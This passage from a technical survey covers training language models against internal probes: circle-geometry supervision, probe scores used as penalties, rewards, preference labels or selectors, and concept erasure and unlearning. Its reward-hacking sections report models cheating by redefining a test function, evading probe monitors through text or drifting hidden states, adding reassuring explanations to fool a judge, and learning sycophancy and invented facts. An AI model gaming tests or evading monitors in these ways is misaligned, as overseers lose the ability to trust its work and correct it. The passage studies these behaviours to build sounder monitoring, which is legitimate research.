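If tidier circles make the model better at month arithmetic, giving the base model tidier circles should help it. Todd and colleagues tested this by running the base model and the geometrically trained model on the same question. At layer 18, they replaced the base model's position on each supervised circle with the trained model's, left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and ran the later layers as usual. This is the test mentioned earlier, which raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying positions from the model trained on answers did no better. The same test for line breaking reduced the error from 13.5 characters to 12.9.

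They then looked for the part of the hidden state that carried the improvement. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%. To find out what these directions contained, they replaced each question's values along them with an average over questions that had the same sum, offset or starting month. Accuracy was still 60.5% with the same-sum averages, but only 22.2% with the same-offset averages and 20.7% with the same-month averages. So the 16 directions mostly carried the sum, which the loss did not include. Training the model to represent the month and the offset more cleanly had also produced a cleaner representation of the sum, outside the supervised circles.

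Copying the circles may have failed because it happened too late in the computation. Feucht and colleagues found that the MLP at layer 18 does the addition, and that editing the month or the offset after this layer no longer reliably changes the answer. If Todd and colleagues copied the circles after the addition, they corrected the two numbers too late to correct their sum. The failure would then be weak evidence about whether cleaner numbers help at earlier layers.

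It is less clear why the base model needed a cleaner sum. For 63% of the questions that it answered wrongly, Feucht and colleagues recovered the correct sum by copying the hidden state into an addition prompt. This suggests that the model fails at converting the sum into a month. But adapters trained on answers hardly helped when placed after about layer 14, where the conversion happens. Perhaps a cleaner sum is easier for the existing later layers to convert.

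### Cause and training signal

The month circles worked as a target for training but not for copying. Copying involves only the layers after the measurement, whereas training changes the layers before it, which also feed other parts of the hidden state.

In line breaking, choosing the target by its causal effect could have been misleading. Removing the three directions in which hidden states for different counts vary most raised the base model's error from 7.6 characters to 22.5 at a width of 150. Removing the helix's three coordinates, which come from probes, had little effect at the widths used in training. But training on the probe coordinates brought the average error to 7.3, while training towards an ideal helix in the causally important directions left it at 13.2. The helix shape was at least part of the reason, since using the base model's own averages as targets in those directions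 gave 9.6, or 7.8 when scaled up a lot.

Geometric supervision is therefore more useful than the copying test suggests, but also less predictable. The loss would be just as low if training had made the circles cleaner but left the sum as noisy as before. Todd and colleagues discovered the improvement in the sum by testing the model's answers and then examining its hidden states.

### Parallel edges instead of fixed positions

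A target can also specify less than a full set of positions. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* uses a game with four nonsense words, each with a correct response of left or right. Occasionally, all the correct responses reverse without warning. After one mistake, a player who understands the game can get the other words right.

The game has two hidden contexts, two responses and two rewards, so there are eight conditions. If we picture the average hidden state for each condition as a corner of a box, the loss trains the network to make matching edges parallel. Switching context should then move the hidden state in the same direction whatever the response and reward. The loss doesn't specify where the corners should be.

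Before training, 16.2% of sessions showed above-chance accuracy immediately after the first mistake. Training on the geometry alone raised this to 43.2%, and ordinary training on sequences from the game raised it to 76.1%. So, unlike in the months task, training on the geometry was clearly less effective than training on the task itself. Applying the loss to the higher layers improved accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, while applying it to the lower layers improved it by 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

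### Intermediate sums in multiplication

When the output loss stops improving, an internal target can supply the missing step. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With ordinary training, the models got fewer than 1% of the products right, and going from 2 layers to 12 didn't help.

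The difficulty is in the middle digits. Write the two numbers with their last digits first, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The running sum for digit k of the product is

ĉ_k = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of ĉ_k is the digit to write, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first running sum is 2 × 4 = 8, so we write 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The third is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, or 4, which completes 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on many such products. The ordinary models quickly learned the digits at both ends, but never learned the fourth to seventh digits from the right.

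Bai and colleagues added a loss on the running sums:

L = L_output + λ · average of (w·a_k − ĉ_k)²

Here a_k is the output of an attention head in the second layer when the model predicts digit k, and w is a linear probe trained along with the model. Each of two heads had its own probe. With this addition, the 2-layer model got 99% of the products right.

The target is a plain number with no prescribed shape. Regression on plain numbers was among the weaker options in the months task, but the multiplication models were also trained with an output loss throughout. The auxiliary loss made the running sum available in the hidden states, and the output loss could then train the model to use it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to multiplication. Someone has to know which intermediate quantity the model is missing.

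### Training attention directly

In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) dropped the output loss and trained on attention scores, which determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Their models classified a text given a few labelled examples in the prompt. Certain attention heads attend to the labels of those examples, and the model tends to output the label that receives the most attention. The loss penalises attention to wrong labels and rewards attention to right ones, so it still requires the correct answer for every training prompt.

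With 512 training prompts per dataset, attention training raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight datasets from 66.6% to 80.2%. Cho and colleagues also compared it with ordinary fine-tuning in a compressed version of the model, which scored 66.0% before training. On the kind of data used in training, ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.3% and attention training 72.5%. On other datasets, both methods left the model less accurate than before training, with ordinary fine-tuning scoring 61.7% and attention training 64.3%.

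### Where the map runs out

Each of these targets requires knowing the right internal structure in advance. Months and character counts are unusually favourable cases because arithmetic determines how the values relate, and researchers had already found the corresponding shapes in a model. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work took place, lists weekdays, months, letters and ages among the concepts whose geometry it has mapped. It also says that the understanding of how such geometry drives behaviour is only beginning.

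Nobody has a comparable map for honesty. June is one month before July regardless of a model's hidden states, but nothing similar determines how far apart a white lie and a fraud should be, or whether they belong on a line, a circle or some other shape. A direction fitted to honest and dishonest examples describes how the model separates those examples, but it doesn't provide an ideal arrangement to correct the model towards.

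Todd and colleagues hope that geometric supervision will be most useful where good answers are scarce or hard to specify, such as in models trained on biological data. Yet they relied on plentiful, checkable answers to choose the layers, the periods and the size of the rings. They could also use those answers to tell that the shuffled target was a bad one, because accuracy had fallen to 10.2%. For a trait like honesty, where reliable answers are much harder to get, a bad target could be hard to recognise.

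## What happens when a probe's score becomes a penalty, a preference label or a reward?

When nobody knows the ideal geometry for a property, as with toxicity or hallucination, researchers can still fit a probe to labelled examples and work with its score. The table lists four ways to use that score, from the most direct effect on the weights to the least:

| Route | Hidden states the probe reads | What training gets from the probe |
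|---|---|---|
| Differentiable penalty | Those of the model being trained | The gradient of the score |
| Reward | Those of the model being trained, or of a frozen copy | A number that scales the update for each response |
| Preference label | Usually those of the original model | Which of two responses to prefer |
| Selection | Those of any model | Nothing, because the weights don't change |

A more direct route gives training more ways to improve the score, and some of them leave the model's responses as they were.

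### Changing the responses or changing their scores

Suppose a model with weights θ writes response y with probability π_θ(y), and a probe gives that response the reward r_θ(y). The reward depends on θ if the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained, because the same text can then earn a different reward after the weights change. The expected reward is

J(θ) = sum over y of π_θ(y) · r_θ(y)

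By the product rule, its gradient has two terms:

∇J = sum over y of r_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + sum over y of π_θ(y) · ∇r_θ(y)

Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, we can write both as averages over the responses that the model samples:

∇J = average of r_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) + average of ∇r_θ(y)

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the model already writes, by changing their hidden states.

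For example, suppose a model answers a rude comment with an insult half the time and a polite reply half the time. A toxicity probe scores the insult 0.8 and the polite reply 0.2, so the expected score is 0.5. Training can lower it to 0.35 by making the insult half as likely (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). It can also lower it to 0.35 while leaving the model as rude as before, by moving the hidden states until the probe scores the insult 0.5 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2).

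Standard policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, use only the first term of the gradient and treat the reward as a plain number. This is correct when a program checks the answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the usual formula requires a reward that does not depend explicitly on the weights. A reward from a probe on the trained model's own hidden states does depend on them, so standard training follows only part of the true gradient. The omission is useful here because the missing term would change the scores without changing the text.

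Running the probe on a frozen reference model makes the second term zero. The frozen model processes the text that the trained model wrote, so the reward depends only on the text.

The trained model's hidden states change under both arrangements, because all responses share the same weights. This drift can affect the reward only when the probe is applied to the model being trained, rather than to a frozen reference model.

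### A penalty on toxic training text

Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried the differentiable penalty on toxicity in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They used a version of the small model Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the aligned version hardly ever writes toxic text. They had the model reply to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset and labelled the replies with a text classifier. They then fitted a logistic regression probe to 500 examples, using the hidden state at layer 20 averaged over each reply.

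To apply the penalty, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and λ is 1. The probe stays fixed, but the gradient passes through it to the model's weights. Wehner and Fritz have in mind someone who wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered scrape of social media without picking up its tone.

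Before training, 22% of the model's replies to toxic comments were toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. The test had 100 prompts, so the two methods differed by three replies, and each had only one training run. Using ten probes in turn instead of one also gave 35%. These results are very weak evidence that the penalty changed the model's behaviour.

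The derivation suggests a reason. The model trains on fixed text instead of sampling responses, so the first term is absent. The penalty can only change how the model represents toxic comments, while L_LM keeps training the model to write them. The probes' AUCs fit this account, although the changes are small. The probes used for the penalty had an AUC of 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.942 and 0.958 after training with the penalty, but new probes fitted to the penalized models did about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

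### A penalty for cheating on tests

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses, so a probe's score can change which ones it writes. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) describes a benchmark for studying this, built around a flaw in a coding environment. Qwen3-4B writes solutions to LeetCode problems, and the function run_tests() checks them. If the model's answer includes its own definition of run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one, and a wrong solution can pass. The prompt includes the function's name but doesn't mention the flaw. The untrained model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, the model cheated in 79%.

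The benchmark compares two ways of using a probe that flags cheating. A penalty lowers a flagged answer's reward by the amount given for a correct solution. Screening drops flagged answers from the update. Neither method passes gradients through the probe.

With the penalty, none of three training runs learned to cheat, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. With screening, one of three did. The benchmark also includes simulated monitors, which use the true labels with some flipped at random. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to cheat, so the less accurate probe did slightly better. But three runs is a small sample, and most runs learned either almost no cheating or a great deal.

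#### Ten runs instead of three

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per method and 400 steps per run. This time, models trained with a probe penalty learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up solving slightly fewer problems than before training.

The most likely reason for the different result is the probe's training data. The earlier probe was trained on answers from the same coding environment, while the new one was trained on other datasets, which would be necessary if nobody knew about the flaw in advance. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three unprotected runs in the same environment, it suppressed cheating in new runs and suppressed it completely when they repeated the original three.

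Accuracy measured before training was a poor guide to how well a penalty would work. To see what accuracy ought to buy, take the rewards in this environment. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if the monitor flags it. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time:

- A cheating answer always passes, and the monitor flags it nine times in ten. It earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average.
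- An honest attempt passes about 35% of the time, and the monitor flags it one time in ten. It earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

So an honest attempt earns more reward on average than cheating. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so cheating earns more. Yet simulated monitors at 70% did at least as well as real probes and text judges that had been as accurate or more accurate before training. The simulated errors are random, so the model can't learn which cheating answers will go undetected. A real probe makes its errors on particular kinds of answers, and reinforcement learning makes those answers more common.

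#### Evasion through text and through hidden states

A model can evade a probe by writing cheating answers that the probe would have missed even before training, or by representing the same answers differently. Wong and colleagues separate the two by running the probe on the same text with the hidden states of the trained model and with those of the original, and taking the difference between the scores as the representation drift.

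In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first found answers that the probe missed. Its hidden states drifted only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. On the probe's scale from 0 to 1, the drift averaged −0.24 with the probe fitted to other datasets. With the probe fitted to the same environment, it averaged −0.32 in new runs and 0.0 in repeats of the runs that had supplied the probe's data. The new runs are more worrying because the hidden states drifted even though the model mostly didn't cheat, so someone who looked only at the answers would have had no reason to distrust the probe.

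A penalty can cause this drift even without a gradient through the probe. One plausible explanation is that low-scoring answers tend to come from low-scoring hidden states, so making those answers more likely also strengthens the computations that produce such states. Two findings suggest that the penalty contributed to the drift. Drift was larger when the penalty made up more of the total reward, though the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24), and there was no drift with screening. In some runs with screening, the model still cheated with answers that the probe missed.

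The strength of the penalty is hard to get right. Light or rare penalties failed to stop the cheating. Heavier ones stopped it more often, but the model could end up learning mainly to avoid the penalty. In the harshest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with the model writing almost only wrong answers.

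Text judges have a similar weakness. When Wong and colleagues used a language model as the monitor, cheating answers increasingly came with reassuring explanations. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge.

#### Sycophancy and invented facts

Wong and colleagues then tried an improved design in two more environments. They lowered the probe's threshold so that it flagged more answers, made the training problems easier, and used screening instead of a penalty.

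In the first environment, patients ask medical questions and suggest a diagnosis, and the model receives half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The simple probe penalty didn't reduce this sycophancy. The improved design reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without this loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

In the second setting, the model writes short biographies and is rewarded for both the number of facts and their accuracy. It earns the most reward by inventing many facts. The simple penalty again had no effect, and the improved design cut the cheating rate by only 9 percentage points. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

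### Rewarding corrections to hallucinations

A probe reward worked better against hallucination in *Features as Rewards*, a paper from Goodfire by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with a method called reinforcement learning from feature rewards, which rewarded the model for correcting claims that were probably false, rather than for adding facts as in the biography environment.

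The method uses four probes, all fitted to the hidden states of the original model. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which checked claims with web search. One training example goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question, from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history.
2. The first probe marks each span of text that makes a checkable claim.
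3. The second probe estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
4. For each flagged claim, a separate prompt asks the model to keep it, retract it or correct it, and to write the text of the retraction or correction.
5. A frozen copy of the original model processes that text. The third probe scores retractions and the fourth scores corrections, using the frozen copy's hidden states.
6. The probe's score, multiplied by two other scores, becomes the reward.

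The other two scores measure whether the text is readable and on topic. The frozen model produces them by answering in words, without a probe. The reward is the product of the scores, so gibberish that scored 0.9 on the probe but 0 for readability would get a reward of 0. Retractions are easier to write than corrections, so Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

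Gemini could have provided the reward directly, but the estimated cost for the first 300 training steps is about $344,000 with Gemini and web search, compared with $3,800 for the probes. Asking Gemma would also have been cheap, but its answers were less informative than its hidden states. In a test on the original model, Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim and picked the best, either by probe score or by Gemma's own rating from 1 to 10. Choosing by probe score resolved the hallucination nearly 15 percentage points more often.

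#### Where the 58% comes from

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This number describes more than the trained weights. At test time the probes kept looking for hallucinations, and the model sampled 32 retractions or corrections for each one they flagged. The system took the more common of the two actions and inserted the version with the highest probe score into the answer. Prasad and colleagues split the reduction into three parts:

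| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less on its own | 10 |
| Corrections already in the answer prevent later hallucinations | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the hallucinations they address | 13 |

Only the 10 points would remain if someone used the trained model without the probes. Those 10 points are a side effect, because the reward scored retractions and corrections, not the original answers.

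More of the 35-point reduction comes from the procedure than from training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that inserting corrections in the same way already gave a 24.9-point reduction with the untrained model. Early errors tend to lead to further errors, so interrupting them helps, and a visible correction may also make the model more careful in the rest of the answer.

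Even with this help, many hallucinations remained. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the ones they caught and properly retracted 36%, but the other 42% were still wrong in some way.

#### Did training fool the probes?

The frozen copy removes any reward for representing hallucinations differently, but the model could still have learned to write text that the probes misclassify when reading the frozen copy. Gemini's verdicts provide a check on this because they don't depend on hidden states. By those verdicts, the trained model's own hallucination rate fell and its corrections improved during training. However, the same Gemini set-up had supplied the probes' labels, so the check isn't fully independent and would miss any consistent errors in Gemini's verdicts. Prasad and colleagues also audited samples by hand.

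The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average after training, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't reduce its hallucinations by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini picked the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems to have stayed the same. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU.

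The reward probes also kept working on the trained model. Choosing corrections by the trained model's hidden states gave about the same success rates as using the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues tested this on only one training run. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour was easier than changing representations. But the reward did not favour changing representations, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a probe on the model being trained.

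Goodfire has since reproduced the method on its own training platform. Some objected, for instance in *ai 177 part 2 wish you were here*, that longer training could still teach a model to mislead the frozen copy.

### Preference labels from a probe

A preference label carries less information than a reward. Wehner and Fritz had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, scored them with the toxicity probe, and labelled the lowest-scoring reply as preferred and the highest-scoring one as rejected. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

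L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, π₀ is the frozen original model, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. The probe's score doesn't appear in the loss. A pair of replies that scored 0.9 and 0.1 has the same label as a pair that scored 0.51 and 0.49, and the labels don't change when the hidden states change during training.

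For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also trained models on labels from the text classifier. They then measured toxicity and tested two sets of probes. They had fitted the held-out probes before training but never used them in it, and they fitted the retrained probes to each trained model.

| | Classifier's labels | One probe's labels | Ten probes' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies (23% before training) | 11% | 14% | 15% |
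| AUC of held-out probes | 0.866 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| AUC of retrained probes | 0.770 | 0.926 | 0.992 |

Preference labels from one probe cut toxicity by over a third, while the differentiable penalty had almost no effect. But the two experiments differed in more than how they used the probe, since the penalty had to counteract a loss that trained the model on toxic comments and DPO did not.

The text classifier's small lead is unsurprising, because the same classifier labelled the examples used to fit the probe and measured the final toxicity. A probe could at best match it on this test. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a proof of concept and didn't expect the probe to do better. A probe would be more useful for a property such as dishonesty, which is hard to judge from text.

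The AUC results are more surprising, since training on the probe's labels left toxicity easier to detect than training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to keep representing toxicity to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. But a model trained on the classifier's labels has to tell them apart too. Perhaps a probe picks pairs that differ along a direction the model already uses, so training can rely on this direction without reorganising the model much. The difference could also be chance, because each result comes from a single training run and Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

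### Choosing among samples

Selection uses the probe's score without training on it. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) uses a probe's score to correct a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Reward models tend to favour sycophancy because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

They fitted a linear probe to the hidden states of UltraRM, a reward model based on Llama 2 13B, as it processed sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

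R̂ = R − λS

Here R is the original reward and S is the sycophancy score, which is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for others. Suppose λ is 0.5, a flattering answer has R = 2 and S = 1.5, and a candid one has R = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The original reward favours the flattering answer, but the corrected reward favours the candid one, 1.75 to 1.25. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the sycophancy term typically varied three quarters as much as the original reward between answers to the same prompt.

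They tested this on requests for feedback on 300 poems. A second model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and they kept the one with the highest reward. Some requests included "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than without the remark. If a model ignores the user's opinion, the two remarks should make feedback more positive equally often. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the gap between the two rates widened with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one.

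Papadatos and Freedman used selection because it is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it is also a less demanding test of a probe. Suppose one answer in 10,000 fools the probe completely. Such an answer appears among 32 samples at most 0.32% of the time, so selection can't choose it more often than that, but reinforcement learning can train the model to give it routinely.

Selection can still fail if the score is too weakly related to the outcome. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), the score came from internal features of a robot-control model that were associated with success in a small pilot. Using the score to choose among candidate actions in a simulator produced much higher scores than choosing at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

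### The same probe as selector and reward

Most of these experiments differ in model, task and probe as well as in how they use the score. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, used one probe in several ways. The model, the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, so a program could check every answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the program's verdicts, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted with an AUC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct.

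Choosing the solution that the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the model with the probe's score as its reward, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by 22 points when they started from an earlier version of the model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The model had learned to produce features of style and structure that had previously accompanied correct answers. The probe's AUC of 0.98 was for solutions the model wrote before this training, and the reward moved the model towards different ones.

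Training may also have changed the role of the probe's direction. Before training, steering along that direction affected accuracy no more than steering along a random one. After training, it raised accuracy by 8 points more than random steering did. This is only suggestive, because the earlier test had 97 cases and its differences in accuracy from random steering, which ranged from −7 to +2 points, looked like noise.

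Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the score from a program that checks the answer, which is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets a low combined score even if the probe's score is high. Accuracy on the model's first answer was 2.8 points higher than with ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant. This safeguard can't be used for hallucination or dishonesty, where probes are used because no program can check the answer.

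## Does training against a probe remove what the probe reads?

The experiments so far used the probe's score to change what a model writes. Other researchers want to remove information from the hidden states, such as an author's race or a text that the model has memorised. One method is to train the network until a probe can no longer detect the information. The probe may then fail because the information is gone, or because it has moved to directions that this probe doesn't read. To find out which happened, researchers fit a new probe after training, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity.

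### The adversary and the attacker

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on small networks that read Twitter messages. An encoder turned each message into a hidden state, and one classifier predicted the message's sentiment from it. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race (estimated from location and wording) from the same hidden state. The adversary trained to lower its own loss, L_adv, while the encoder trained on

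L = L_task − L_adv

which falls when the adversary does worse. Like the discriminator in adversarial representation engineering, the adversary keeps learning as the hidden states change.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about the 50% that guessing scores, but the training had removed only some of the information. Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same messages. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that the encoder had never seen. Without adversarial training, an attacker reached 64.5%. Using five adversaries at once brought the attacker down to 54.8%. With ten, the model could no longer learn the main task.

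A new classifier can also make the leak look bigger than it is. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments on gender and age, and tested the attackers on messages from other collections. After adversarial training, an attacker predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy in the original collection and 52.6% on messages from 100 other authors, where it was not significantly better than guessing. Attackers on networks without adversarial training did no better on those messages. Much of the recovered signal therefore came from coincidences in one sample. The paper did not retest race, which had been the easiest attribute to recover.

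### Erasing a direction exactly

Projection can remove a direction from a network's vectors without training the network. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) fit a linear classifier, remove its direction from every vector, fit another classifier to what is left, and repeat. They call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They used it to remove the difference between words associated with men and words associated with women from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%.

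Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated rounds with a formula. They prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean. It is therefore enough to make the means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, W rescales them so they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, this removes one direction.

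This guarantee covers only the loss that a classifier minimises, such as cross-entropy, and does not extend to AUC. Suppose a reading is always 0 for one class, while for the other it is 1 in three cases out of four and −3 in the fourth. Both classes average 0, so the condition of equal means holds. But a random member of the second class scores above a random member of the first 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can therefore still be informative by AUC after LEACE has made the class means equal.

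The guarantee also covers only linear probes and a fixed set of hidden states. Later layers are nonlinear and can compute the concept again from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn to remove a concept from a whole network. If the weights then change, the class means may separate again.

All of these methods can also damage information that the network needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a network that predicts people's professions and should ignore their gender. If the two correlate in certain ways in the data, a probe for gender gives some weight to profession, even when the gender features alone would classify everyone correctly. Marks and Tegmark found the same tilt in truth probes. Projecting out the tilted direction mixes the two features, and enough rounds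 of INLP can erase both. Adversarial training has a related weakness, because several encodings can hold the adversary's accuracy at 50%, and training on the main task may favour one that still contains gender.

### A probe for memorised text

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) study training in a language model. They focus on whether the model has memorised a text, which matters for privacy and copyright. Most of their experiments use Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 70 million parameters. They collected seven texts that it predicts very well, including the openings of common software licences and the filler text "Lorem ipsum", and paired each with a paraphrase in a similar style that the model has not memorised. They placed 24 neutral openings, such as "Here is a passage:", before each text and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

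A probe trained on the MIT licence can identify it by its words, whether or not the model has memorised it. Rupa and Andy therefore fit a logistic regression to six of the seven pairs, test it on the remaining pair, and repeat until they have tested every pair. Accuracy above chance means that memorised texts have something in common that the probe can detect in a text it wasn't trained on.

To allow for other differences between the texts, they subtract the accuracy of the same test on two sets of paraphrases. The remaining gap in the original model averaged 32 percentage points across the layers. A network with random weights had a gap of 19 points, so the average alone is weak evidence of memorisation. Two other results suggest that the signature in the original model is real. The random network's gap had vanished by the last layer (−4 points), while the original model's was still 24 points.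 In a larger test on 30 documents from the model's own training data, accuracy reached 0.965 at layer 3, against an average of 0.556 with shuffled labels.

The direction the probe finds contributes little to the model's recitation of memorised texts. When Rupa and Andy removed it from the hidden states at layer 4, the log-probability of those texts fell by at most 0.116 per token, and later layers partly rebuilt the signature.

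### Aligning one number per layer

Probe-geometry alignment, or PGA, trains the model until the probe's reading is the same for a memorised text m and its paraphrase c. At layer d the probe supplies a direction w_d of length 1, and the alignment term penalises the difference between the two readings:

L_align = average over layers of (w_d·h_d(m) − w_d·h_d(c))²

The full loss weights this term by λ and adds another term to protect the model's general ability. If the two hidden states differ by (3, 4) and w_d is (1, 0), the penalty is 3² = 9, and the 4 does not affect it.

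Rupa and Andy train LoRA adapters of rank 16. They apply the loss to all six layers, at the last token only, and refit the probe every 25 steps to keep its direction up to date.

They measure forgetting by the drop in the log-probability of the memorised texts. PGA lowered it by 3.25 nats (natural-log units), which divides a probability by about 26. Perplexity on other text rose from 191.1 to 215.5. They use the ratio of the old perplexity to the new, 88.6%, to measure how much capability the model retained.

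To find out whether aiming at one direction helps, they replaced the alignment term with the squared distance between the whole hidden states, which would be 25 in the example, and kept the rest of the recipe. They tried four weights:

| | Recall suppressed (nats) | Cost on other text (nats) | Suppressed per nat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA, λ = 1 | 3.25 | 0.055 | 59.4 |
| Whole difference, λ = 0.001 | 4.27 | 6.107 | 0.7 |
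| Whole difference, λ = 0.01 | 5.58 | 4.665 | 1.2 |
| Whole difference, λ = 0.1 | 4.76 | 0.532 | 9.0 |
| Whole difference, λ = 1 | 5.44 | 1.781 | 3.1 |

PGA was 6.6 times as efficient as the best of the four alternatives, measured as recall suppressed per nat of side effects. The size of this advantage is uncertain because PGA's side effects were very small, so a small change in them changes the ratio a lot. On a second set of texts, they were 0.121 nats, which lowers PGA's ratio from 59.4 to 26.9. PGA also suppressed less recall in total than any of the alternatives, and suppressing the last few nats may cause larger side effects.

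It is also unclear how much of the forgetting comes from the alignment. Penalising the whole difference gave between 4.3 and 5.6 nats of suppression, even as the penalty's weight changed a thousandfold. Removing the probe's direction had hardly affected recall, so the aligned model must have forgotten the texts through changes beyond the one number per layer that the alignment term constrains.

### Comparing unlearning methods by probe

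Rupa and Andy ran four other unlearning methods on the same seven texts. Gradient ascent raises the ordinary loss on the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as a rejected answer, and IDK trains the model to say that it doesn't know. RMU, as described earlier, pushes hidden states towards a random vector. The last column gives the accuracy of a new probe at layer 6, with a correction for probes that do worse than chance:

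| | Recall suppressed (nats) | Capability retained | Corrected probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 100% | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 1.9% | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 38.9% | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 67.0% | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 79.4% | 0.929 |
| PGA | 3.25 | 88.6% | 1.000 |

PGA has the best trade-off between forgetting and capability in this table, but the worst probe result of the five methods. The other methods had no access to the probe, and their probe readings hardly changed even where the model could no longer recite anything. RMU did not suppress recall, which suggests that its settings did not suit this model, so its row is weak evidence about RMU in general.

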